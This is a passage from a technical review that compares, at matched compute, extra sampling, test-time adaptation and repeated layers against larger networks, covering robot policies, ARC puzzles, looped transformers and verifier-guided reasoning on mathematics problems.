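| MoDE | 4.01 | 4.12 |

Each weaker policy with sampling still did worse than the next stronger policy without it, even though the last column gives the best of several sampling settings. The action errors in the RoboMonkey experiments follow a similar pattern. Sampling with the 7-billion-parameter verifier reduced the error of the small version of the Octo policy from 0.196 to 0.166. CogACT, a 7-billion-parameter policy, had an error of 0.145 with a single action, probably for less inference compute. But these policies also differ in architecture and training data. SpatialVLA, with half as many parameters as CogACT, had a lower error, 0.137.

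The trade-off between more candidates and a larger policy has thus not been measured for robots, and theory doesn't settle it. Robot demonstrations are expensive to collect, so a larger policy may have too little data to use its extra capacity, which would favour more candidates. But a learned verifier stops finding better actions after a few candidates, which would favour a larger policy once the budget allows more than that. A direct test would train one architecture at several sizes on the same demonstrations, give each size as many candidates as the budget allows, count the verifier's FLOPs, and measure completed tasks under a fixed deadline. Without such a test, the results don't show how large to make a new policy. The case for sampling is strongest for an existing policy, where a few candidates and a small verifier raise the success rate with little extra compute.

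## Adaptation at test time: more gradient steps or trials, or a larger network

An agent can use part of its compute to learn the task at hand, whereas a robot that samples candidate actions leaves its policy unchanged and is no better at the task after a hundred decisions than before the first. One way to learn is through gradient updates, which change the network's weights to fit examples or experience from the new task. The other is through further trials, in which the agent attempts the task again with fixed weights and its network uses a memory of the earlier attempts. The Sokoban agents' thinking steps are neither, because they give the agent no new information.

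*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines test-time scaling as extra computation with frozen parameters, which includes further trials but excludes gradient updates. Both add to inference FLOPs, however, because the agent performs them after training to reach its decision.

### The cost of an adaptation step

One gradient step on one input takes about as much compute as three forward passes, a ratio that *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) also uses. Ten steps take as much as about 30 passes, and producing the answer takes one more. With the same compute, a designer could instead run a network 31 times larger once or draw 31 answers from the original network.

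In practice, a gradient step usually uses several inputs, and the adapted network makes more than one decision. If an agent takes S gradient steps on batches of B inputs and then makes D decisions, the compute per decision, in forward passes, is

1 + 3 · S · B / D.

An agent that learns from its own experience must also collect it, which raises the total from three passes per move to four. An extra trial without weight updates takes one pass per move. The table applies these rules to typical cases, assuming all episodes and trials are the same length.

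| Adaptation | What follows it | Forward passes per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gradient steps on 1 input | 1 answer | 31 |
| 1 gradient step on 10 examples | 20 answers | 2.5 |
| 10 gradient steps on 10 examples | 20 answers | 16 |
| 1 gradient step on 200 episodes of own experience | 1 episode | 801 |
| 1 gradient step on 200 episodes of own experience | 10,000 episodes | 1.08 |
| 12 trials held in memory | 1 trial | 13 |

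Adaptation uses most of its extra compute once, like thinking steps before the first move in Sokoban. The longer an agent stays with a task, the less this adds per action, and the smaller the unadapted network that would use the same total compute.

Updating only a few parameters can still take most of the compute of a full gradient step. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) tries updating only the input embeddings of small networks that apply the same layers repeatedly. The backward pass must still go through every layer to reach the embeddings. It skips only computing the gradients for the other weights, so in a plain network a step takes about as much compute as two forward passes instead of three. Gradient steps also must run one after another, so they take longer than parallel samples with the same FLOPs.

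### What extra gradient steps add

Gupta (2025), in *Adapting to High Dimensional Concept Space with Metalearning*, measured the effect of extra gradient steps on small artificial tasks. Each task was a hidden logical rule over 8, 16 or 32 yes-or-no features, and the network was given ten labelled examples before it classified new ones. Gupta used meta-learning, which trains the starting weights so that a few gradient steps on a new task work well. Going from one step to ten improved results by 5 to 8% on simple rules and by 15 to 20% on complex ones. Gupta attributes the larger gain on complex rules to their error surfaces having more local minima (2.8 on average, against 0.3 for simple rules), which a single step can't get past.

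By the count above, ten steps take 6.4 times as much compute per answer as one. All the networks had five layers of 128 units, so the experiment doesn't show whether a network 6.4 times larger would have gained more from a single step. Gupta also meta-trained the ten-step networks with ten steps, so some of the gain may come from better starting weights.

The quality of a gradient step can matter as much as the number of steps. In *Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, Beikmohammadi, Khirirat and Magnússon (2026) trained a 360-parameter policy to move towards six goals and tested it on three new ones. The policy reached the new goals in 75% of episodes without adaptation and in up to 86% after one gradient step. A specialist policy trained on the same goal with a large budget reached it in about 90% of episodes, so one step closed most of the gap.

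That step needed many episodes. An estimate from 20 episodes was too noisy to help, one from 100 gave 80% success, and one from 200 raised the average return from 1.53 to 1.94. Beikmohammadi and colleagues never tried more than one step. The adapted policy was only about 4 points behind the specialist, so further steps could add little on this task, and a larger network would help only if it also improved the specialist.

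For a very simple model, Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Training Provably Improves Transformers as In-context Learners*, calculate how much a single step can gain. A one-layer linear transformer reads n examples with d features each and predicts the output for a new input. The true outputs are a weighted sum of the features, with weights β. In the noise-free case, the pretrained model's expected error is

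‖β‖² · (d + 1) / (n + d + 1),

and the best single gradient step on k further examples lowers it by about

‖β‖² · k / (k + d) · d³ / (n + d)³.

If n, k and d are equal and large, the error before the step is about ½‖β‖² and the step removes 1/16 of ‖β‖², an eighth of the error. Even with unlimited extra examples, one step removes only a quarter of the error. The gain also shrinks as the prompt gets longer, because the model has already learned much of the task from the prompt.

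Gradient steps can also reduce later compute. In a second experiment, Gozeten and colleagues fine-tuned TabPFN, a pretrained network that makes predictions by reading a whole data table as input. It then matched its earlier accuracy with a third to a fifth as many rows. Attention compute grows with the square of the number of rows, so a table five times shorter cuts it about 25-fold for every later prediction.

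### ARC puzzles

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that links them and produce the output grid for a new input. Each puzzle has its own rule, so test-time training has become a popular approach. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) relies entirely on this approach with CompressARC, a network that starts untrained and learns each puzzle at test time. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved in ARC's public training set.

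| Gradient steps per puzzle | Solved within 2 guesses | Solved within 1,000 guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.25 | 6.75 |
| 200 | 14.25 | 23.5 |
| 500 | 27.5 | 40.75 |
| 1,000 | 31.75 | 46.5 |
| 2,000 | 34.75 | 52.75 |

Doubling the steps from 100 to 200 added 12 points to the score under the official limit of two guesses, while doubling them from 1,000 to 2,000 added only 3. At 2,000 steps, the 400 puzzles took 130 hours on a consumer graphics card, or about 20 minutes each. The network often generated the right grid without ranking it among its first two guesses (last column). Between 500 and 2,000 steps, the 1,000-guess score rose by 12 points and the two-guess score by about 7, so the official score reflected only part of the improvement. On the separate evaluation set, CompressARC solved 20% of the puzzles with two guesses.

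Test-time adaptation can reverse the ranking of network sizes. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) compares a larger model with a smaller one that had more training on ARC-style puzzles. The larger model scored higher when the two answered directly and when they voted over several transformed versions of each puzzle, but the smaller model scored higher when both were fine-tuned on each puzzle at test time. Fine-tuning raised scores at every size. The paper's hypothesis is that long training on ARC establishes the basic concepts in the early layers, which leaves more room for test-time learning.

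A designer who compared the two models before adaptation would therefore pick the wrong one. But the models differed in training as well as size, so the reversal doesn't show that small networks adapt better in general. The comparison also isn't matched on FLOPs. Each fine-tuning step takes more compute in the larger model, so if both models took the same number of steps, matching FLOPs would put the larger one at a further disadvantage.

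According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), the contest for ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the benchmark, gives a solver four Nvidia L4 processors and at most 12 hours for 240 hidden puzzles, or 12 processor-minutes per puzzle. Within that limit, the 27-billion-parameter language model Qwen3.8-27B can write about 62,000 tokens per test input, which is enough for one long attempt but not two.

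If every pass uses all the parameters, the same FLOPs would cover gradient updates on about 21,000 tokens. A pair of the largest grids, 30 × 30 cells each, takes about 1,800 tokens at one token per cell, so the model could train on one such pair only about 11 times. Thousands of gradient steps are possible only with a much smaller network. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* fitted 12,000 to 15,000 steps into the contest's limits and scored 6.67% on one half of the hidden puzzles. *Multi-Perspective Transformers in ARC-AGI-2 Challenge* (Talley, Adekunle and colleagues, 2026) reports 21.7% on the evaluation set for a small language model, but it combined test-time training with a method for merging predictions, so the score doesn't separate the two effects.

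### Trials held in memory

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) presents AdA, an agent that adapts without changing its weights. It acts in a simulated 3D world where hidden rules create or destroy objects. In one task it must hold a black cube that doesn't exist at the start. Bringing one pair of objects together creates the cube, but bringing another pair together destroys the objects AdA needs. AdA keeps its memory when the world resets after each trial, so it can try pairs in the first trials and go straight to the right one later.

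The team scored each agent by its reward in the last trial, relative to a version of AdA fine-tuned on the test tasks. AdA improved with more trials on over 80% of the tasks, and going from one trial to two helped especially. On the black cube task, AdA scored close to the fine-tuned agent after eight trials.

The team also trained agents whose Transformer, the part that holds the memory, had 6 to 265 million parameters. After the same number of training steps, larger agents scored higher, and their advantage grew with the number of trials.

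The ranking changed when the team held total training FLOPs equal, at 2 × 10²⁰. The best agent had about 57 million Transformer parameters, and larger ones did worse. With that compute, the largest agent got 5 billion training steps, against 23 billion for the 57-million-parameter agent. Longer memory still helped at equal FLOPs. When the team counted only the FLOPs for learning, and not those for acting, larger agents were still better, though by less than at equal steps. The team suspects that inefficient single-step runs on their hardware inflated the FLOPs for acting.

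These comparisons match training compute, so they don't show which agent is best for a fixed compute budget per decision. The paper's FLOP estimates do show which setups would use equal compute when acting. Acting takes 2.6 billion FLOPs per frame for the 23-million-parameter agent and 27.4 billion for the largest, so the smaller agent could run about ten trials with the compute the largest uses for one. Extending the smaller agent's memory from 600 to 4,200 time steps raises its FLOPs per frame sixfold, to about the level of the 57-million-parameter agent with a memory of 1,800. The team did not compare scores for either pairing. Each extra trial also takes 10 to 40 seconds in the environment in AdA's tasks, time that a larger network doesn't need.

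If a network attends to its whole history, the compute for each trial also grows with the number of earlier trials. *METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this growth by storing one summary per trial. Its agent adapts through both trials and gradient steps. Within a trial, the agent's memory is a small set of weights that it updates with one gradient step at every move, while the rest of the network stays fixed.

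Najar and colleagues tested what the gradient updates contribute by switching them off while keeping the summaries of earlier trials. Success dropped sharply in mazes where the only reward was at the goal, but hardly changed on a set of robot tasks in which the agent could see the goal. On a pushing task with a hidden goal, the agent without updates improved from trial to trial but was still behind the full agent after 25 trials, so the extra trials did not make up for the missing updates.

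### Plain retries as a control

An agent that needs only one success will do better with more attempts even if it learns nothing from them. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, at least one of four attempts will succeed 76% of the time. AdA's score avoids this effect because it counts only the last trial, and an agent without memory would on average score the same in every trial.

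Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested for this effect in *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, using a language-model agent on 87 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1. After each failure, a second agent read the record of the attempt and rewrote the first agent's memory of useful skills. The second agent was told only that the attempt had failed, not why. The control group retried with the original memory, and both groups shared the same first attempt.

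| Memory | Attempts allowed | Tasks solved, of 87 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 30 |
| Original | 1 | 28 |
| Original, plain retries | 4 | 51 |
| Rewritten after each failure | 4 | 53 |

The number of solved tasks rose from 30 to 53 with adaptation, but plain retries, the control, account for nearly all of that gain. Adaptation solved seven tasks that retries did not and missed five that retries solved, a difference well within chance. Two runs with identical memory differed by 5.7 percentage points.

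Yu and colleagues also measured success per attempt, which extra attempts can't raise. On the 56 tasks where the agent had learned a skill, the success rate rose from 17.4% to 21.9%, but the confidence interval for the increase includes zero. The effect was clear on one task that they ran 16 times with each memory, where the agent succeeded 15 times with the adapted memory and 7 times with the original. Adaptation may therefore help a lot on a few tasks. The two groups had equal numbers of attempts but not equal FLOPs, because the second agent's reading and rewriting adds compute that plain retries don't need.

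For gradient updates, the corresponding control is the original network using the same FLOPs for extra samples. By the earlier count, the answer after ten gradient steps on one input would have to beat the best of 31 answers from the original network.

### Adaptation and network size on one FLOP axis

Neither the ARC studies nor the work on trials in memory compares adaptation with a larger network at equal inference FLOPs. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) does compare the compute used by gradient steps with that used by larger models. Its method starts with a policy trained on recorded experience to reach any goal. When the agent receives a particular goal, the method selects related recorded experience and fine-tunes the policy on it. The method needs no new data and performed significantly better than existing algorithms on standard benchmarks.

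The size of the matching network depends heavily on how often the agent fine-tunes. Suppose each round of fine-tuning takes 100 gradient steps on batches of 256 recorded moves, which takes as much compute as 76,800 forward passes. With one round per episode of 1,000 moves, the matching network is about 78 times larger than the original. With a round every 100 moves, it is about 769 times larger. Networks that large may be far too big to learn from a fixed set of recordings, so the fair comparison for adaptation, as for floq, is with the best network of any size up to the matching size.

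## Language models that repeat their layers: repetition or distinct layers

Language models allow an unusually clean test of repetition against size, although predicting the next token is not an agent task. Researchers can build models that use almost the same inference FLOPs per token and differ only in whether they repeat a few layers or run through many distinct ones. Robot policies and adapting agents rarely come in such matched versions.

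An ordinary transformer passes each token through a stack of layers, each with its own parameters, while a looped transformer repeats one block of layers. Most designs run a prelude of a few layers once, repeat the block, then run a coda once to predict the next token. Before each repetition, a small layer mixes the prelude's output back into the token's internal state. A looped transformer does all its repetitions within one token, whereas the recurrent Sokoban agents carry their state from move to move.

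### Twenty layer passes in every model

Schwethelm and colleagues trained 116 models, 29 for each of four designs, which run the block 1, 2, 4 or 8 times. Every model makes 20 layer passes per token. The prelude and coda have two layers each, and the other 16 passes go through the block, which has 16 layers run once, 8 run twice, 4 run four times or 2 run eight times. At equal width (the number of values a model holds per token), the designs therefore differ only in their number of distinct parameters and use the same inference FLOPs per token, apart from the mixing layer, which adds 1.7% to 6.7%. Their training FLOPs per token also match.

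The models were trained on educational web text at six compute budgets, with several widths at each. The measure is the loss on held-out text, in nats. This loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct next token. A loss 0.05 nats higher means the model assigns the correct token about 5% less probability on average.

Schwethelm and colleagues fitted one law to all 116 runs:

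L = E + A · (N_once + r^φ · N_rec)^(−α) + B · D^(−β).

Here r is the number of repetitions, N_once is the number of parameters in the prelude and coda, N_rec is the number in the block, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains however large the model and its training data, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The only change from the standard scaling law for language models is the factor r^φ, which is the number of distinct blocks equivalent to one block repeated r times.

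Repetition would add nothing if φ were 0, while at φ = 1 a block that runs four times would be worth four distinct blocks, and all four designs would tie at equal compute. The fit gave φ = 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53. A block that runs four times is therefore worth 4^0.46, or about 1.9, distinct blocks, but uses as much compute as four.

For example, an ordinary 20-layer model with 50 million parameters per layer has 1 billion parameters. The version that runs its block four times has 8 distinct layers and about 410 million parameters, including the mixing layer. By the law, its prelude and coda count as 4 layers and its block as 1.9 × 4 = 7.6, for a total of 11.6 layers, or 580 million parameters. The looped model therefore performs like an ordinary 580-million-parameter model trained on the same number of tokens, but it uses as much compute as the 1-billion-parameter model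 because it makes 20 layer passes.

The table gives the same calculation for each design. Parameters and equivalent size are relative to the ordinary model of the same width, and equivalent size excludes the small mixing layer.

| Repetitions | Distinct layers | Parameters | Equivalent ordinary size | Extra loss at equal training compute (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 100% | 100% | – |
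| 2 | 12 | 61% | 75% | 0.03 to 0.06 |
| 4 | 8 | 41% | 58% | 0.05 to 0.08 |
| 8 | 6 | 31% | 46% | 0.09 to 0.12 |

The last column compares the best model of each design at each training budget. The best looped models were wider than the best ordinary ones, so they used more inference FLOPs per token, yet they still had a higher loss. Schwethelm and colleagues also trained two models of equal width, with one and four repetitions, at about 20 times the largest of these budgets. The loss was 2.047 with one repetition and 2.108 with four, so a gap of 0.061 nats remained at the larger scale. The two models' inference FLOPs match to within about 3%, but the comparison rests on a single run of each.

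### How training changes the value of a repetition

The exponent φ depends on how the model is built and trained. Truncated backpropagation sends gradients through only the last few repetitions, in this case the last half, instead of all of them. This saves about 30% of the training FLOPs per token and leaves compute to train on more text. At equal training compute, truncation lowered the loss, but it also lowered φ from 0.45 to 0.38 on the four budgets that Schwethelm and colleagues used for this test. Each repetition contributed less, and the best models became wider to compensate, which raises the inference FLOPs per token.

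Hyperconnections keep two parallel copies of the state between repetitions and learn how to mix them. They also lowered loss, but had the opposite effect on φ, raising it to 0.65, and the best models became narrower. With two repetitions, the looped model matched or beat the ordinary one at some budgets, but the ordinary model didn't have hyperconnections and might also have improved with them.

*Truncate or Not?* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separately varied the number of repetitions and the number that receive a training signal, in nearly 600 runs. Truncation, which gives the signal only to the last repetitions, helped only when the number of repetitions was fixed in advance. At equal training compute, a model with four repetitions that all received the signal beat one with eight repetitions, of which only the last two received it, by 0.009 to 0.028 nats at all five model sizes.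 The four-repetition model also runs its block half as often at inference.

### Fixed parameters instead of fixed FLOPs

Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, reached a more favourable conclusion about repetition by holding the number of parameters fixed. Parcae is a looped transformer that repeats the middle third of its layers. During training, the number of repetitions varies at random around a chosen mean. The model limits how much of the state carries over between repetitions, because in earlier designs the state could grow until training failed.

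Prairie and colleagues first fixed the model size and the training compute, so that more repetitions meant fewer training tokens. At 140 million parameters and a small budget of 10^18 FLOPs, the ordinary model scored 7.9 on CORE, a set of 22 language tasks, and the one that repeated its layers scored 7.6. With 64 times the budget, the model that averaged ten repetitions scored 16.2, against 15.0 for the ordinary one. A small model gains less and less from extra text, so repetition becomes a better use of training compute as the budget grows. The best number of repetitions was roughly proportional to the budget raised to the power 0.40.

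The model with ten repetitions makes about four times as many layer passes per token as the ordinary one, so the comparison does not match inference FLOPs. The next table takes inference FLOPs into account. Its last column, calculated from the number of layer passes, gives the number of parameters a model applies per token, counting a repeated parameter each time it is applied.

| Model | CORE score | Parameters applied per token |
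|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 370 million | 17.5 | 0.37 billion |
| Looped, 370 million, 8 repetitions | 20.0 | about 1.2 billion |
| Ordinary, 770 million | 22.4 | 0.77 billion |
| Looped, 770 million, 8 repetitions | 25.1 | about 2.6 billion |
| Ordinary, 1.3 billion | 25.5 | 1.3 billion |

The looped 770-million-parameter model nearly matches an ordinary 1.3-billion-parameter model but uses about twice the inference FLOPs. The looped 370-million-parameter model uses about as many FLOPs as the ordinary model and scores more than 5 points lower. In these comparisons, repeating layers saves memory but takes more inference compute to reach similar performance.

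The law with φ = 0.46 reproduces both results. Repeating layers is better than running them once but worse than running the same number of distinct layers. In Parcae's case, the block keeps its size, and r repetitions multiply its worth by r^φ, which grows with r for any φ above 0. In the case that Schwethelm and colleagues studied, the total number of layer passes is fixed, so the block must shrink to 1/r of its size. Its worth is then multiplied by r^φ/r = r^(φ−1), which falls with r for any φ below 1.

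### Extra repetitions at test time

A looped model can also run its block more or fewer times after training. Prairie and colleagues found that the loss then follows a saturating exponential in the number of test-time repetitions T:

L(T) = L_∞ + Z · e^(−zT).

L_∞ is the loss the model approaches as repetitions increase, and Z and z are fitted constants. Each repetition removes the same fraction of the remaining excess loss above L_∞, so if four repetitions leave a tenth of the excess, eight leave a hundredth. A 140-million-parameter model trained with eight repetitions had a loss of 3.28 after one repetition, 2.97 after four and 2.95 after eight.

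The gains from more repetitions at test time level off near the mean number of repetitions in training. The excess loss above the limit L_∞ shrinks exponentially with T, the number of repetitions at test time. Across models, the exponent is proportional to T divided by the training mean, so a model trained with twice as many repetitions needs twice as many at test time to remove the same share of the excess. More repetitions in training lower L_∞, but more at test time can't bring the loss below it.

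Training for more repetitions also has limited value. In the fit by Xiong and colleagues, a fully trained block is worth about 1.9 distinct blocks after two repetitions, 2.5 after four, and never more than about 3. In *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026) fitted a similar bounded law to models with up to 8 repetitions and tested it on models with 16. In that test, its typical error was 0.009 nats, compared with 0.031 for a power law like r^φ. Schwethelm and colleagues treat their power law as an approximation that holds before saturation.

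Two repetitions are the strongest option for an ordinary looped model because they come so close to matching two distinct blocks. Xiong and colleagues found that such a model stayed within 0.008 nats of the best non-looped one at equal training compute, with 27% to 32% fewer parameters. With 8% more training compute, it was 0.007 nats better. In that pair, the looped model had 344 million parameters and the non-looped one 471 million. The looped model still uses roughly 10% more inference FLOPs per token because about half of its parameters run twice.

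### Restoring the lost parameters

A looped model has fewer parameters than an ordinary model with the same FLOPs, so its higher loss could come from the repetition or from having fewer parameters. Mixture-of-experts models make it possible to test the two causes separately. Their layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, but run only a few for each token, so a designer can add parameters without adding FLOPs.

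*SMELT* (2026) compares looped models with ordinary ones, matching FLOPs per token, total parameters and the key-value cache to within about 4% each. In one example, the looped model runs the middle 6 of its 12 layers twice. Its width shrinks from 1,280 to 1,056 to offset the extra passes, and the number of experts per layer rises from 192 to 288 to restore the parameters. The looped models had a lower loss at every size, up to 54 billion parameters. They needed 7% to 10% less training compute than the ordinary models to reach the same loss at a budget of 10^20 FLOPs, and 15% to 18% less at 10^21.

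The best number of repetitions was again small. In a test on one of the smaller models, the loss was 1.945 without repetition, 1.926 with two repetitions, 1.939 with three and 1.936 with four. Each added repetition requires a narrower network to keep compute equal. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) reports that, with changes that stabilise deeper repetition, results at fixed FLOPs improved up to four repetitions and stayed level at five and six.

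These gains suggest that the missing parameters cause much of the deficit in ordinary looped models. Another explanation, from Chen and colleagues, is that a token can be routed to different experts on each repetition and so use new parameters. The analysis in *SMELT* only partly supports this, since the two passes chose largely the same experts and the second pass mainly strengthened the changes made by the first.

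### Reasoning tests

Loss on ordinary text may understate how much repetition helps reasoning. The survey *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Saunshi and colleagues that compared a model that runs a 12-layer block twice to a model with 24 distinct layers. Both used the same inference FLOPs and were trained on 250 billion tokens. The looped model was worse at predicting text, with a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 7.90 against 7.40, but it scored higher on mathematical word problems, at 34.3 against 29.3.

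At the scale they tested, Schwethelm and colleagues could not confirm that looped models have an advantage on reasoning. They refitted φ to the loss on different kinds of test question and got 0.58 for factual knowledge and 0.71 for reading comprehension, both higher than for plain text. On word problems and simple reasoning tasks, the designs differed no more than repeated runs of the same design did. In the pair trained with 20 times the compute, the looped model trailed its counterpart by 0.081 nats on factual knowledge and matched it on reasoning.

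The evidence from larger models with matched parameters is more favourable to repetition. Bai, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Looped MoE Language Models under Matched Budgets*, trained mixture-of-experts models with 69 and 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. Using a quarter to a third of the layer passes to run the same layers a second time raised the average score on four benchmarks by 1.2 and 2.3 points. The largest gains, 2.9 and 4.1 points, were on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. On MMLU, which tests knowledge across many subjects, the gains were 0.6 and 1.9 points.

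Chen and colleagues compared test-time repetitions with a larger network. Their looped model has 1.3 billion parameters and activates 0.3 billion per token. The ordinary model is about twice as large by both measures, and both models used the same training compute. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, TriviaQA contains factual questions, and the last column averages 14 benchmarks.

| Model | Repetitions at test time | Inference FLOPs, relative | BBH | GSM8K | TriviaQA | Average |
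|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, larger | 1 | 1.0 | 29.8 | 42.9 | 39.8 | 50.2 |
| Looped, smaller | 1 | 0.4 | 18.6 | 10.5 | 18.2 | 36.6 |
| Looped, smaller | 2 | 0.8 | 26.7 | 30.0 | 24.1 | 43.0 |
| Looped, smaller | 3 | 1.1 | 30.1 | 41.0 | 25.6 | 46.0 |
| Looped, smaller | 5 | 1.8 | 31.8 | 41.2 | 27.0 | 46.9 |

At three repetitions, where inference FLOPs are nearly equal, the smaller model is about level on the two reasoning tests and far behind on factual questions. Two more repetitions raise its average score by 0.9 points and its inference FLOPs by about 60%. This pattern fits the idea that a model needs parameters to store facts but can reuse the same parameters for reasoning. But the smaller model also trained on about half as many tokens, roughly 3 trillion against 6 trillion, which may explain some of its weakness on facts.

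### Tiny networks on puzzles

Puzzles require few stored facts, and repetition can go much further on them. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, a two-layer network with 5 to 7 million parameters that solves a puzzle by repeatedly improving a draft answer. In each round, the network updates an internal state six times, using the puzzle and the current draft, and then updates the draft once. Each improvement step has three rounds, and the model takes 16 steps at test time, so each layer runs 336 times. The model scored about 45% on the original ARC-AGI benchmark and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

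One of its tests, on difficult Sudoku puzzles, comes close to comparing networks at equal inference compute. The two-layer network with six updates per round makes 42 layer passes per improvement step and solved 87.4% of the puzzles. A four-layer network with three updates per round makes 48 passes and solved 79.5%. The network with more distinct layers thus did worse with slightly more compute, the reverse of the result for ordinary language models.

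Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes the decline to overfitting, since the models trained on only 1,000 original puzzles and altered copies of them. With so little data, a model with extra parameters can memorise the examples, and sharing layers prevents some of that. Language models train on billions of tokens, so a model with extra parameters has more to learn. The puzzle model also needed a full training signal, and the share of Sudoku puzzles it solved fell to 56.5% when the signal passed through only the last update of the state and of the draft.

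## Language models on reasoning problems: more samples or a larger model

A looped model repeats computation for each token. Researchers can also use more compute without changing the network by having it write more text, either several answers to the same question or longer reasoning before a single answer. Most of the studies use mathematics problems because a program can check the final answer.

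### Ways to use extra tokens

All the methods below build on a chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning step by step and ends with an answer.

- Majority vote, also called self-consistency: the model answers the question many times with some randomness, and the most common final answer wins. This needs no verifier.
- Best-of-N: as with the robot policies, the system returns the candidate that a verifier scores highest. A weighted version adds up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and returns the answer with the largest total.
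- Verifier-guided search: the verifier is a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution as well as the finished text. In beam search with 16 candidates, for example, the model writes 16 versions of the first step, the verifier keeps the best 4, and the model writes 4 continuations of each. This repeats until the solutions are complete.
- Revision: the model reads its earlier attempts and writes a new one.
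- Longer reasoning: developers train the model to write long chains of thought in which it checks and corrects its own work.

A verifier as large as the model, reading every candidate once, roughly doubles the FLOPs of sampling.

### Matching the method to the difficulty

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) made the first full comparison of these methods with a larger model. They used a version of Google's PaLM 2-S and 500 test questions from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. To train the verifier without human labels, they had the model finish sample solutions 16 times from a given step. They used the results to estimate how likely that step was to lead to a correct answer, and trained the verifier to predict this estimate. For revision, they trained the model on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed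 by a right one.

They then sorted the test questions into five groups of about 100, according to how often the model solved each question in 2,048 attempts. The best method differed between groups. On the two easiest groups, beam search did worse as its budget grew, because it found solutions that the verifier scored too highly. Some of these solutions contained repetitive steps that added nothing, and others stopped after one or two steps. On the next two groups, beam search consistently beat best-of-N. On the hardest group, no method made much progress. Revision was most useful on easy questions, where it worked best to use the whole budget for one chain of revisions. On harder questions, several independent chains worked better.

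Snell and colleagues' adaptive strategy uses the method that worked best on held-out questions for each difficulty group and budget. Adaptive search with 16 generations did about as well as best-of-N with 64, and adaptive revision with 64 generations beat best-of-N with 256. But the strategy requires an estimate of each question's difficulty. To estimate it without the correct answers, they averaged the verifier's scores over 2,048 samples per question, eight times the largest search budget, and did not count this compute. The fourfold saving is therefore available only when difficulty can be estimated with little compute.

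### How many samples a larger model is worth

Snell and colleagues compared the adaptive strategy with a model that has about 14 times as many parameters and gives one answer. They also wanted to count the larger model's extra training compute, so they needed to know how many samples that compute could generate.

Take a small model with P parameters that trains on D_pretrain tokens and generates D_inference tokens over its working life. By the usual rule, training takes X = 6P · D_pretrain FLOPs and inference takes Y = 2P · D_inference. A model M times larger, trained on the same text, takes M(X + Y). The small model can then use k times its normal inference compute, where

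X + kY = M(X + Y).

Solving for k gives k = M + (M − 1) · X/Y, and since X/Y is 3 · D_pretrain/D_inference,

k = M + 3(D_pretrain/D_inference)(M − 1).

The first term is the larger model's inference compute, and the second converts the training compute that the small model saves into extra samples. For M = 14, k is 14 + 39 = 53 when the two token counts are equal. As the model generates more text over its life, the second term shrinks towards zero and k falls towards 14. That limit is the inference-matched comparison, the strictest test for the small model.

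The formula leaves out the verifier. The conference version, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2025), uses 4 FLOPs per parameter and token for the small model's inference instead of 2, which changes the 3 in the formula to 1.5. With equal token counts, k is then 33.5. The experiments did not change. The three settings had 0.16, 0.79 and 22 generated tokens per training token in the preprint, and 0.08, 0.40 and 11 in the conference version. Both sets give a k of about 258, 63 and 16.

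The newer formula still favours the small model because it also doubles the larger model's inference FLOPs, although that model answers once and needs no verifier. Without this doubling, k becomes M/2 + 1.5(D_pretrain/D_inference)(M − 1), which is 26.5 when pretraining and inference token counts are equal and 7 when only inference counts. Matching inference compute alone would therefore mean comparing the larger model with seven verified samples from the small one, fewer than half as many as in the most demanding of the three settings.

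### The split by difficulty

The small model generally did better on easy questions, and on medium-difficulty questions when k was large. The larger model did better on the hardest questions, and did better more often as k shrank. Depending on difficulty and k, using the compute at test time instead of on the larger model changed accuracy by +27.8% to −37.2% in relative terms with revisions, and by +19.1% to −52.9% with search.

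A simple calculation explains much of this split. If each answer is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^k:

| Chance that one answer is correct | 14 answers | 53 answers | 258 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 99% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 13% | 41% | 93% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 23% |

These figures assume a verifier that never makes a mistake. Suppose instead that the verifier accepts every correct answer and also 5% of the wrong ones, and that the system returns one of the accepted answers at random. With many samples, its chance of being right approaches

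p / (p + 0.05 · (1 − p)),

which is 90% for p = 30%, 17% for p = 1% and 2% for p = 0.1%. Further samples can't raise it. On hard questions, the small model needs a much better verifier as well as more samples, whereas a larger model can raise p directly.

Snell and colleagues also varied the quality of the verifier. With majority vote instead of a verifier, the small model generally did worse than the larger one. When they flipped a random 20% of the verifier's predictions, the small model could still outperform the larger one on easy and medium questions, but only when k was large. It could also do so without a verifier if it had been trained to revise, so training can partly replace a verifier.

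### A 1-billion-parameter model against one with 405 billion

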